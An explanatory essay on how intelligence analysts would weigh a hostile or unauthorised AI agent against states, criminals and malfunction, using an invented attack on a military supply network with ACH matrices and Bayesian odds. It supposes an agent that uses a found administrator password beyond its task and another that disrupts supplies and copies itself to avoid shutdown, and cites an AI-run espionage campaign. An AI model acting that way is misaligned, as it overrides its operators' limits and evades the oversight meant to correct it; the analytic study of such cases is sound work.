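# How intelligence analysts would weigh a hostile AI against states, criminals and malfunction

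## How analysts choose between explanations of an incident

In security work, attribution means finding out who or what caused a harmful event. When a computer system important to national security fails or is attacked for unknown reasons, technical investigators recover logs and code. Intelligence analysts then judge which explanation the evidence supports and how sure anyone can be. They usually consider foreign states, criminals and malfunction. An AI system acting on its own is now another possible explanation, because AI systems can operate software without a person directing each step. Analysts start by giving this explanation a very low probability, and they have little precedent to compare it with.

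### One incident, four explanations

In an invented case, thousands of orders change over one weekend in the network through which a country's armed forces obtain fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Whoever or whatever changed them logged in with stolen credentials and made the changes far faster than people could have typed them. Nobody has demanded a ransom. On one server, investigators find code they recognise from the toolkit of a hacking group that works for a foreign state. On Monday the defence secretary asks who did it.

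If a state was responsible, officers of a foreign government or hackers working for it altered the orders to slow military supply or to see how the armed forces would react. The toolkit code fits this explanation best. If criminals were responsible, they did it for private gain. The missing ransom demand counts against extortion, but a demand may still arrive, and a gang that wants to divert goods has no reason to send one. If the cause was a malfunction, a bad update or a faulty reordering program changed the orders without anyone intending it. The stolen credentials are strong evidence against a malfunction but don't rule it out, because the theft may be an older, separate event that was discovered only because the fault made people look. An AI agent (a program built around an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools) may also have altered the orders without a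 person telling it to.

The four explanations overlap. A state can direct an AI agent to break into the network, in which case an AI system did all the work but a government made the decision. Criminals can do the same. An agent with a badly set task looks very like a malfunction. Suppose logistics staff told an agent to clear the backlog of late orders, and it did so by rewriting quantities and delivery dates, using an administrator's password it had found in a file. No enemy was involved, and an engineer might well report it as a bug. There are also mixed cases. A foreign service might launch an agent against one target, and the agent might then move on to a logistics network that no officer had picked. Criminals might also steal the credentials and sell them to a state.

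An analyst who wants to assign probabilities to explanations needs a list on which no two can both be true, so she has to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases. One workable rule is to ask who or what chose to alter the orders. If an officer chose and an agent obeyed, the case belongs under "state". If a program merely executed fixed instructions with a bad result, it belongs under "malfunction". The agent with the backlog belongs under "AI acting on its own", because the staff had neither asked for the changes nor permitted them. The rule can be hard to apply, because the decisive instructions may be in a foreign service's files, where the analyst can't read them. An insider with a grudge fits none of the four categories, so a careful list ends with an entry for other explanations.

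"AI acting on its own" covers two claims. An unauthorised AI action is one that an AI system chose itself and that its developer and operator had not permitted, whatever its aim. The hostile-AI hypothesis is much narrower, holding that an AI system caused the event in pursuit of aims of its own that conflict with those of the people harmed. The backlog agent meets only the first definition, because it was pursuing the aim that the staff had given it. An agent that cut off supplies to prevent its own shutdown would meet both.

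Every case of a hostile AI in this sense is also a case of unauthorised action, so the hostile-AI hypothesis can never be more probable than the hypothesis of unauthorised action. Evidence of unauthorised action does not count in full as evidence of hostility, because analysts might prove beyond doubt from logs that an agent changed the orders and still not know its aim.

### Structured analytic techniques

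The first striking thing the analyst hears about on Monday morning is the toolkit code, which suggests a state. Without a procedure to follow, she would read every later item in that light. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND, describes two biases that would pull her this way. Anchoring keeps a judgment close to the first important piece of information. Confirmation bias leads people to look for information that supports what they already think, and to interpret what they find in the same way. The report also lists groupthink, the preference for agreement within a group, and mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as one's own leaders would. Mirror imaging could mislead an analyst about an AI agent at least as badly as about a foreign leader,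 because if she asks what an attacker would gain from the altered orders, she has already assumed a motive that a human would recognise.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for analysts, describes two further biases that matter here. People judge an event more probable when they can easily recall or imagine something similar. This can make an AI explanation seem less likely, because real cases are scarce, or more likely, because films about hostile AI are common. People also tend to see events as parts of an orderly pattern and to resist the idea of accident, which makes them less inclined to accept malfunction as the explanation.

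A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure meant to lay out an analyst's assumptions and reasoning so they can be checked. US agencies adopted these techniques after intelligence failures. A RAND study of analytic tradecraft quotes a commission on the intelligence that preceded the 2003 Iraq war, which found that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". Artner and colleagues report that the agencies greatly increased their use of the techniques in the years that followed. The practice also spread beyond the CIA. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, wrote a companion handbook for its own courses, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), and Marine Corps Intelligence worked with RAND on a set of 28 models and techniques for the battlefield.

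Advocates argued for the techniques mostly from common sense. If a procedure targets a known error of thought and seems to reduce it, agencies have reason to use it. That argument is sensible, but it is no substitute for testing the techniques. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work. Many analysts also thought them too slow for short deadlines, which would matter if a defence secretary wanted an answer by Monday. Advocates replied that using a technique early saves time later, in editing and in coordination with colleagues.

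Diagnostic techniques, one of the CIA's three families of analytic techniques, make assumptions, arguments and gaps in the evidence more visible. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down every premise behind their view and challenge each in turn. In the logistics case, the premise that most needs checking is that the presence of the group's code shows the group was involved, since code leaks and other people copy it. The CIA's primer illustrates the check with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, where it might have kept investigators from narrowing the suspect's profile too early. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is also a diagnostic technique. Analysts compare every explanation with every item of evidence and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer devoted a chapter to the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA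 published in 1999.

Analysts use contrarian techniques to challenge the prevailing view. In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best possible case for an explanation that the group rejects. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, analysts take an event they consider unlikely but grave and work out how it could come about. In "What if?" analysis, they assume that the event has already happened and explain how. For the altered orders, they would take it as proven that an AI agent acted on its own, then ask where it ran, how it obtained the credentials and what records it must have left behind. This does not make the AI explanation more probable, but it gives investigators a list of things to look for. Without such a list, they might never collect the evidence that could confirm the explanation or rule it out.

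Analysts use imaginative techniques to generate ideas that nobody has yet put forward. The most familiar is brainstorming. Another is red team analysis, in which analysts reason from an adversary's position. This is difficult when the adversary is a foreign general and harder when it is an AI agent. Imaginative techniques matter early in the analysis of an unprecedented incident, because later steps can't assess an explanation that nobody has listed.

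### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

The techniques help analysts lay out explanations and evidence. To work out how far an item of evidence should change a judgment, analysts can use probability theory, which a household example can illustrate.

A woman comes home and finds her kitchen window open. Either a burglar has been in or she forgot to close it. Suppose burglars break into homes like hers on one day in a thousand. That figure is the prior, the probability of an explanation before considering the evidence of the case. Next she asks how likely an open window is under each explanation. Suppose burglars leave it open half the time, while on ordinary days she forgets to close it one day in fifty. An open window is then 25 times as likely if a burglar came as on an ordinary day. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by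 its probability under the other.

She can combine the two figures by counting days. Out of 100,000 days, a burglar comes on 100, and on 50 of those she finds the window open. No burglar comes on the other 99,900 days, but on 1,998 of them she has left the window open herself. Burglary therefore accounts for 50 of the 2,048 days with an open window, or about 2.4 per cent. This is the posterior, the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Burglary remains improbable because it is so rare, even though an open window is 25 times as likely on a day with a burglar as on a day without one.

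Then she notices that her laptop has gone. Suppose that burglars take it four times out of five, and that on an ordinary day it is missing for some innocent reason once in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is now 800, and the posterior after the window becomes the prior for the laptop. The odds on burglary move from about 40 to 1 against to 20 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 95 per cent. This calculation is valid only if, within each explanation, the open window makes a missing laptop neither more nor less likely. Analysts call evidence like the laptop diagnostic because it is much more probable under some explanations than under others. A kitchen light that a timer turns on every evening is not diagnostic. Machine speed in the logistics case is almost as uninformative, since a state's script, a criminal's script, a faulty program and an AI agent are all fast.

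The burglary sum works because insurers and police forces count burglaries. Nobody has a comparable count of AI agents that tampered with military supplies.

### Directive 203 and the wording of judgments

Once analysts have reached a judgment, US agencies must word it according to Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and it arose from the same failures as the techniques. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), Congress acted because of the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which used terms of confidence without explaining them. A 2004 law required an evaluation of whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of Directive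 203 followed in 2007.

For probabilities the directive provides seven bands and two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
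| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts should use only one set of terms. If they mix the two, they must add a note that the terms express the same assessment of probability. On this scale, burglary is rated "almost no chance" on the evidence of the open window alone, and just reaches "almost certain" when the missing laptop is added. However, the scale begins at 1 per cent. An explanation with a probability of one in ten thousand has no term of its own, and calling it "remote" groups it with explanations several hundred times more probable. This is a real defect when assessing a hostile AI, whose probability may well be below 1 per cent. The directive also prescribes no calculation for choosing a band.

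Confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns how well founded a judgment is. Under the directive, analysts may base it on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example but does not define the levels. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so they could not write "We have high confidence that a state very likely altered the orders." They could instead write, "A state very likely altered the orders. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate, because it depends on code that others could have copied."

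The public record shows no revision of Directive 203 in 2025 or 2026. The latest approvals listed in *IC Analytic Standards*, the intelligence community's own account, date from January 2015 and June 2023. Technical amendments since 2015 have introduced annual training for analysts and rearranged the office that hears complaints about bias, but have not changed the probability terms. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, records changes to other directives in early 2025 and none to 203, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the technical amendments. Stronger evidence comes from a 2026 trade news article, ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, which reports that new DIA guidance still directs analysts to follow Directive 203.

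The directive does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, so if the evidence that a criminal gang altered the orders sits in police files, it may reach the defence secretary without following the same rules on wording. ODNI also says analysts must identify and assess plausible alternatives to their main judgment, particularly where an unlikely event could have a high impact. They should also name the indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. An AI system acting on its own inside a military supply network is a clear example of such an event. An analyst therefore cannot leave it out of the paper merely because she thinks it improbable, though she can if she judges it implausible. The directive does not define "plausible".

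## The four explanations in a matrix of competing hypotheses

By Wednesday the analyst has four explanations for the altered orders and more evidence than she can hold in her head. *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* (Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, 2006) cites research that people have difficulty handling four variables while solving a problem and find five nearly impossible. Analysis of competing hypotheses gets round this limit by having the analyst write down one small judgment at a time. Richards Heuer devised the method at the CIA in the 1970s, and *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes his work as still widely influential.

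### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer designed the method to break a habit that decision analysts call satisficing, in which an analyst picks the answer she suspects is right, checks whether the evidence fits it, and stops looking once it does. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer objected that most of this evidence usually fits other answers too.

In step 1, a group of analysts with different backgrounds lists every possible explanation before anyone judges how likely each one is. They may drop an explanation only if positive evidence has disproved it, because once they drop one that is merely unproven, nobody looks for evidence that might support it. The AI explanation is unproven, so it stays. The analyst's list has a state, criminals, a malfunction, an AI acting on its own, and a catch-all for anything else, such as the insider with a grudge. Heuer thought that more than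 seven explanations might be unmanageable.

In step 2, she lists the evidence and arguments for and against each explanation, including her own assumptions and things that have not happened. For each explanation, she asks what she would expect to see if it were true, and why she might not be seeing it. She lists the missing ransom demand and three new findings. The intruder changed a dental clinic's orders as readily as a tank brigade's. When staff shut off the stolen account on Sunday, the changes resumed within a minute from a second stolen account. No foreign government has moved forces, made a threat or otherwise taken advantage of the confusion.

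Step 3 is the matrix, with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. She works row by row, asking whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and looks for diagnostic items. In her table, a minus means the item would be surprising if the explanation were true.

| Evidence | State | Criminals | Malfunction | AI on its own | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | + | + | − | + | + |
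| Changes faster than typing | + | + | + | + | + |
| No ransom demand | + | − | + | + | + |
| State group's code on one server | + | + | − | + | + |
| Trivial and vital orders changed alike | − | − | + | + | + |
| Switch to a second account within a minute | + | + | − | + | + |
| No government exploits the confusion | − | + | + | + | + |
| **Minuses** | **2** | **2** | **3** | **0** | **0** |

Some of these marks are debatable. The clinic's orders count against a state only if a state would focus on combat units, and against criminals only if they wanted goods they could sell. The toolkit code gets a plus under criminals and AI because anyone can reuse leaked code. The catch-all gets a plus in every row, since some unlisted explanation could always fit.

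In step 4, she reconsiders the wording of the explanations and moves evidence with no diagnostic value, in this case the speed of the changes, to a separate list. In step 5, she works down the columns and tries to disprove each explanation. Heuer's rule is that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Pluses matter much less, because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable explanation.

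In step 6, she asks how the ranking would change if a few key items of evidence were wrong or misleading. In step 7, she reports the relative likelihood of all the explanations and her reasons for rejecting some of them. Heuer warned that a reader could take "probably true" to mean anything from 55 to 85 per cent. In step 8, she names future events that would change her mind. A late ransom demand would revive the case for criminals. Similar tampering in a country with none of the same enemies would weaken the case for a state.

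The table supports fairly well the conclusion that a malfunction alone did not alter the orders. Counting the three minuses against a malfunction overstates the case, though, because they are not independent. An older break-in, unconnected with the fault, would explain both the stolen credentials and the toolkit code. It would not explain the switch to a second account just after staff had shut off the first, so most of the case against a malfunction rests on that switch. The table gives no reason to prefer a state to criminals. It ranks an AI acting on its own above every other named explanation, although nothing in the evidence points specifically to an AI.

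### Why the AI explanation comes first

One reason is that the analyst filled in the table without recording how probable each explanation was beforehand. Foreign states have broken into military networks for decades, while no AI agent is known to have tampered with military supplies on its own, yet both explanations start with an empty column. Heuer wanted something like this because he thought analysts should spend more time on the explanations they considered less likely, and he found that the method commonly raised their estimates of those explanations. That helps an analyst who might otherwise have ruled out the AI explanation on Monday morning, but it will mislead her if she reads the number of minuses as a probability.

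She can add the missing precedent to the table, because Heuer allowed assumptions to count as evidence. A new row reading "no known case of this kind" would give the AI column a minus. But that minus would weigh the same as the one for the clinic's orders, and the AI explanation would still lead, with one minus to the state's two. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the burglary calculation, when the priors are far from equal, as they are here.

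The AI explanation also benefits from being vague. The analyst could mark the clinic's orders as surprising for a state because she had an idea of what a state would want, but she had no such idea about the AI. If the intruder had altered only ammunition orders, or only orders from one port, she would still have put a plus in the AI column, because an AI with unspecified aims might have done any of these things. The catch-all scored zero for the same reason.

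The mistake becomes clear when the analyst uses probabilities. Suppose a state would change trivial and vital orders alike in one case in ten. An AI with no stated aim might produce that pattern or any of 19 others, all equally likely as far as the analyst knows, so the pattern has a probability of one in 20. On these invented figures, the evidence favours the state by two to one, although the matrix shows a minus for the state and a plus for the AI. An explanation that could fit any result gives each particular result a low probability. Heuer offered an optional refinement that would catch this mistake, in which the analyst replaces each plus or minus with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true.

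The columns also overlap, although the method is meant for "plausible and exclusive hypotheses" (Wheaton, 2019, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*). A state that uses an AI agent fits two columns at once. In September 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that the Chinese state had probably sponsored. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, against about 30 targets. An analyst who found an agent's traces in a victim's logs could easily have entered them as support for "AI on its own", even though they were equally consistent with "state".

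The rule about who chose the act puts that campaign under "state", but it does not help when two explanations are each partly true. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a paper on reasoning from effects to causes, notes that analysts using ACH rely on judgment alone to decide how competing explanations interact and when to commit to one. It proposes a formal operator for the interaction and a threshold that an explanation must pass before anyone commits to it.

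### Splitting the AI explanation into versions

In Heuer's fourth step, the analyst can reword her explanations and add finer distinctions. She can replace "AI on its own" with versions specific enough for evidence to disprove. Three such versions would be useful for this incident. She also adds a state-directed agent as a subdivision of "state".

The strayed agent began by working for a foreign service against another target, then moved on to the logistics network without permission. The backlog agent belongs to the armed forces' own logistics staff, who told it to clear late orders. The self-preserving agent, a specific form of the hostile-AI hypothesis, disrupts supplies to stop people from shutting it down.

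| Version | Orders it would change | Likely response to a block | Records to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed agent | Those that matter to the sponsor's plans | Tries another account or waits for an operator | An operator's instructions |
| Strayed agent | Whatever it could reach from its first target | Tries another account without waiting | An earlier break-in at the intended target |
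| Backlog agent | Late orders, whoever placed them | Looks for another way to finish the task | The task, in the staff's own system |
| Self-preserving agent | Those affecting its computers or the people who could stop it | Hides or copies itself elsewhere | Computing capacity that no identifiable person obtained |

Evidence can now count against the AI explanation. A foreign group's code on the server would be unexpected if the backlog agent was the culprit, and investigators can check whether the altered orders were late. A dental clinic's order for gloves has no obvious bearing on anyone's ability to shut down an AI system, so the self-preserving agent gets a minus in that row. The strayed agent still has no minuses. However, that version requires both that a foreign service launched an agent and that the agent strayed, so it can't be more probable than either claim alone. It also requires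 an earlier break-in somewhere else, and it becomes much less plausible if investigators search the likely places and find nothing.

She should divide the probability she would have given the AI explanation as a whole among its versions. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) shows the value of considering the different versions of each explanation in another dispute. Extreme likelihood ratios tend to appear when people use simplified models and ignore those versions.

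Suppose the analyst assumes that an AI acted on its own, and assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the backlog agent, 30 per cent to the strayed agent and 10 per cent to the self-preserving agent. She then estimates the probability of each of two items of evidence under each version, treating the items as independent within a version.

| Version | Share before | Trivial and vital orders alike | Foreign code | Share after |
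|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog agent | 60% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 7.7% |
| Strayed agent | 30% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 92.1% |
| Self-preserving agent | 10% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.3% |

For each version she multiplies the share by the two probabilities, then divides the result by the total for all three. Within the AI explanation, the hostile version falls from one chance in ten to about one in 400. The figures are invented, but they show that the same evidence could make an unauthorised AI action more probable overall while making a hostile AI less probable. A matrix with a single AI column would hide this difference.

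### Telling a directed agent from one acting on its own

If investigators establish that an agent changed the orders, the next dispute is whether a person directed it. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into technical questions about how an intrusion worked, operational questions about the attack's structure and the attacker's profile, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. They expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. Investigators can use logs to establish how an agent got in, but they usually need other evidence to find out whether an officer wanted it there.

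Tempo is the most visible clue but one of the weakest. In the campaign that Anthropic detected, agents did most of the tactical work even though a state was probably behind them, so an analyst should expect long stretches at machine speed from a directed operation. Pauses are more informative, especially when they are present. Suppose the logs would show pauses that match one country's working day in 40 per cent of directed operations and 5 per cent of self-directed ones. Finding the pauses would then favour human direction by eight to one. If they are missing, the probabilities are 60 and 95 per cent, which favours a self-directed agent by only about 1.6 to one.

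Target choice is better evidence when there are several victims. If the same agent hit a logistics network, a shipping company and a port that all serve one planned deployment, someone who knew about the deployment probably chose them. If the agent moved from one reachable machine to the next regardless of what the machines were for, that would fit a strayed agent. Analysts can't distinguish these patterns from one victim, and a state may choose unimportant targets to see how the defenders react.

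Investigators can also learn from what the agent does when they block it. An agent that stops, stays quiet for six hours and returns with a new method may have been waiting for its operator. An immediate switch to another account, as happened on Sunday, proves little, because an operator could have told the agent in advance to try every account it had. Defenders may learn more by blocking the route to the orders while leaving an equally easy route to something else. An agent that keeps trying to reach the orders has a fixed objective, though that objective may come from an operator or from the logistics staff's own task. An agent that starts securing its own access instead is more consistent with the self-preserving version, but human intruders protect their access too.

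An agent with nobody behind it must also pay for or steal the computing capacity it runs on, and restart itself after a shutdown. A person can do all of this for a directed agent, but each time he steps in he risks leaving a trace that identifies him. A cautious operator therefore has good reason to leave even these tasks to the agent, which may make a directed operation look self-directed.

The AI developer's records could settle whether a person directed the agent or it acted without authorisation. If the agent ran on a company's model, the company may hold the instructions that started it, the account that sent them and the agent's intermediate steps. An instruction to alter ammunition orders would be close to decisive evidence that a person directed the agent. A harmless instruction, followed by steps that led to the supply network, would point to unauthorised action. But an operator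 can download an openly available model and run it on his own machines, which leaves no records with any developer. Finding no records at the developers would therefore be only weak evidence against either possibility.

Heuer advised analysts to ask, before writing that there is no evidence for an explanation, whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true. His example was India's 1998 nuclear tests. US intelligence had reported no signs that India would test soon, but there would also have been no signs if India was hiding its preparations. In the case of the altered orders, "no evidence that an AI acted on its own" means little until someone has asked the developers.

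### Four techniques to use alongside the matrix

A key assumptions check is most useful on the marks that decide the ranking. Both of the state's minuses depend on assumptions about what it wanted, one that it would have concentrated on combat units and the other that it would have exploited the confusion within days. If the intrusion was a rehearsal, or a test of how quickly the armed forces would notice, neither assumption holds and both minuses disappear, which brings the state level with the AI explanation at zero. The check should also cover the question itself. The DIA's primer warns against questions that presuppose their answers, such as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" The defence secretary's "Who did it?" presupposes that somebody did, and so leaves out a malfunction before the analysis begins.

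In high-impact/low-probability analysis, the analyst works through the consequences of an explanation she still considers unlikely. She considers how a self-directed agent could remain in the network, and what would happen if the government blamed a foreign state. Staff might restore the orders from a backup, and the agent might change them again while ministers prepared to retaliate against the wrong country. Under every explanation on the list, it would be sensible to copy the affected servers before anyone wipes them and to isolate the network during the repair. A formal exercise also makes it acceptable for her to raise the subject. A CIA paper on strategic surprise lists both analysts' fear of crying wolf and pressure for consensus and "clean story lines" among the obstacles to discussing unlikely outcomes.

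"What if?" analysis produces leads by working backwards from the event, as an article in the US Army War College's *War Room* describes. Suppose a strayed agent altered the orders. Before changing thousands of them, it may have changed one or two to see whether the system would accept them. Before that, it must have found the stolen credentials, and before that, reached a machine from which the network was visible. Investigators should therefore look for a few odd, quickly reversed orders in the weeks before the weekend, which they would otherwise have had no reason to do.

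Deception detection deals with evidence that an adversary has arranged. Pope and colleagues distinguish simulation, which shows something false, from dissimulation, which hides something true. *Midway Revisited*, by Stech and Elsaesser of the research organisation MITRE, describes a prototype, partly automated procedure for detecting deception that uses a version of ACH. In the logistics case, the row about the dental clinic needs to be checked for deception. The state has a minus in that row because the choice of targets looks senseless, but a foreign service that wanted to disguise its attack as the work of a runaway agent would choose senseless targets. The analyst therefore can't count that row against the state until she has considered how easily a state could have staged it.

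The toolkit code raises the opposite worry, that someone planted it to incriminate the group. If there is even a 5 per cent chance that another intruder would plant or reuse the code, finding it is at most 20 times as probable if the group was responsible as if it was not. Without that allowance, she might have put the ratio in the thousands. The DIA's primer recommends considering possible deception alongside the source's reliability and the information's quality and relevance, because reviewing it separately yields less insight. Heuer likewise suggested adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could fake each item.

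### Criticism of the method's logic

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, advise intelligence organisations not to mandate ACH or training in it, because experiments found little or no overall benefit. Critics have also attacked the reasoning behind the method, starting with the count of minuses.

Suppose three items of evidence count against a state, and each is half as probable if a state was responsible as if it was not. Only one item counts against criminals, but it is a thousand times less probable if they were responsible than if they were not. The state has more minuses in the matrix, but its three items together reduce its odds only eightfold, while the one item against criminals reduces their odds a thousandfold. Pope and colleagues conclude that when evidence is uncertain and people behave irrationally, the most likely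 explanation may even be the one with the most evidence against it. They think Heuer's emphasis on disproof suits science better than intelligence, because physical processes do not try to deceive anyone.

They also object to discarding weak evidence in step 4. Six independent items, each 1.5 times as probable under one explanation as under another, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 11. An analyst who discards them as undiagnostic loses that information. She also becomes easier to deceive, since an adversary will put most of his effort into faking the strong indicators and may neglect the weak ones.

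Another error is to confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Pope and colleagues take an example from Stech and Elsaesser in which analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infer a nuclear programme, because they associate the gas with uranium enrichment. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil-producing country may well have it without any such programme. An analyst could make the same mistake with machine speed by concluding that a fast-moving incident was very probably the work of an AI agent because an AI agent would very probably work fast.

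The formal alternatives replace pluses and minuses with numbers. In a Bayesian version, analysts apply the burglary calculation to every explanation and every item of evidence. Pope and colleagues prefer subjective logic, which also records how much of a judgment is ignorance. An opinion consists of a belief *b*, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, together with a base rate *a*. The expected probability is *b* + *a* × *u*. When there is no evidence, *u* is 1 and the expected probability equals the base rate. An AI explanation with a base rate of one in a thousand would therefore start there, rather than at the same probability as the others. The software also measures how far the conclusion depends on each item and whether the evidence conflicts, which may be a sign of deception.

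These versions correct the count, but they require numbers that nobody has. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that almost all intelligence problems concern events that can happen only once, and that the observer must decide the probabilities of such events arbitrarily. This is especially true of a self-preserving AI, because there are no past cases to consult. Subjective logic lets the analyst state this ignorance, but the calculations are generally too laborious to do by hand. The overlap between columns also remains a problem, because the method Pope and colleagues use still requires explanations of which only one can be true.

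Heuer had answered part of this criticism in advance. He called the count "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than the rest, and told his readers, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also said no procedure could guarantee a correct answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel report that the intelligence community still believes ACH encourages critical thinking and reduces bias, though it has rarely been tested.

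Heuer's answer is fair about the count, but it leaves the hardest part, weighing the evidence, to the same unaided judgment that the method was supposed to improve. His stronger argument is that the matrix provides a record. A colleague who thinks the AI explanation was judged too leniently can point to the row about the dental clinic and ask what kind of AI would have done that.

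## What a very low prior does to the conclusion

The analyst's colleagues accept that an AI acting on its own belongs in the matrix, but they disagree about how probable it was before any evidence came in. One says one in a hundred and another says one in a million, and neither has a count of past cases to support the estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence could lead them to very different conclusions.

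### Bayes' rule in odds form

The burglary calculation counted days, but it is quicker with odds. Odds are the probability that an explanation is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in a hundred is odds of 1 to 99. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, Zlotnick wrote the rule as *R* = *P* × *L*, where *P* is the prior odds, *L* is the likelihood ratio and *R* is the revised odds. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

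To call an explanation "likely" under Directive 203, the analyst needs a probability of at least 55 per cent, or odds of about 1.22 to 1. Dividing 1.22 by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio her evidence must reach. The last column below shows how many strong items of evidence that would take, where a strong item is 20 times as probable if an AI acted on its own as it would be otherwise.

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 5% | Ratio needed to reach 55% | Strong independent items needed for 55% |
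|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 121 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 526 | 12,200 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 52,600 | 1.2 million | 5 |

The evidence from the supply network falls far short of most of these figures. If the logs show no pauses that match a working day, the earlier figures favour a self-directed agent by a factor of about 1.6. Suppose also that the indiscriminate choice of orders is four times as probable if an AI acted on its own, the quick switch to a second account 1.5 times as probable, and the toolkit code a third as probable. Multiplying these factors gives a ratio of 3.2, which raises a prior of one in a hundred to about 3 per cent and one in 10,000 to about one in 3,100. Although the matrix ranked this explanation first among the named ones, it remains very improbable with either prior.

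These ratios are invented, and each compares the AI explanation with an average of all the others, weighted by their probability. The hostile-AI hypothesis needs an even lower prior. If the prior for unauthorised action by an AI is one in 1,000, and one in ten such actions is hostile, the prior for a hostile AI is one in 10,000.

However, a prior of one in a million may be the wrong figure to use, because the analyst already knows that something tampered with the network. An explanation's rarity counts against it only to the extent that the alternatives are more common. If an AI agent would tamper with this network on one weekend in a million, and all causes together would do so on one in 10,000, an AI would be responsible for one in a hundred of those incidents.

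One item of evidence can hardly supply a ratio of 12,200. It would have to turn up no more than once in 12,200 cases when something else was the cause, and forgeries and honest mistakes are probably more common than that. Suppose a developer's records show that an agent received a harmless instruction and then took its own steps into the supply network, and that forgery or misreading had one chance in 500 of producing such a record if no AI had acted on its own. The ratio is then at most 500, which raises a prior of one in 10,000 to just under 5 per cent, even though most people would regard the record as close to proof. If an analyst finds that result absurd, either her real prior is higher than one in 10,000 or she trusts the record more than she said.

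### Three reports of one log

Several moderately strong items of evidence can together overcome a very low prior, even when one alone can't. Three independent items with a likelihood ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 8,000, which raises the probability from one in 10,000 to about 44 per cent. A fourth would raise it to about 94 per cent.

But suppose the three items are an engineer's report, a contractor's summary and a cable from an allied service, all based on the same server log. The analyst then has only one independent item, with a ratio of 20, and the probability is 0.2 per cent. If she counted the documents as three independent items, her estimate would be more than 200 times too high. She can easily make this mistake because they arrive on different days with different letterheads.

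Zlotnick dealt with the problem by counting events instead of reports. He treated successive photographs of the same missile site under construction as a single unit of evidence. Extra reports of an event could raise only its reliability rating *r*, the probability that the information was accurate. Where a report might be invented, he used the rating as an exponent, so that *R* = *P* × *L*^*r*, where *R* is the revised odds, *P* the prior odds and *L* the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 20 from a source with a rating of 0.5 shrinks to about 4.5. The exponent is a shortcut, since a full calculation would need to include how likely an invented report is under each explanation.

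### Zero priors and missing explanations

If the prior is zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice that only logically impossible claims should have a prior of zero. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, traces the name to Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Someone who gives zero probability to a drunk being able to predict coin flips will still give it zero however many flips the drunk gets right.

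Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, called zero probabilities "in a sense, unreasonable". Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* gives a reason. Anyone who starts from a probability between 0 and 1 would need infinitely strong evidence to reach 0 or 1, so observation can't justify either.

An analyst can also introduce a zero when rating the evidence. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of forecasts that CIA analysts made in the 1970s, Schweitzer warns that rating a single item impossible under a hypothesis eliminates that hypothesis for good. He avoided this by replacing every zero with a very small number. In the logistics case, a colleague might write that an AI acting on its own could never carry a state group's toolkit. That entry would remove the AI explanation from the calculation, even though the strayed agent might well carry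 the code.

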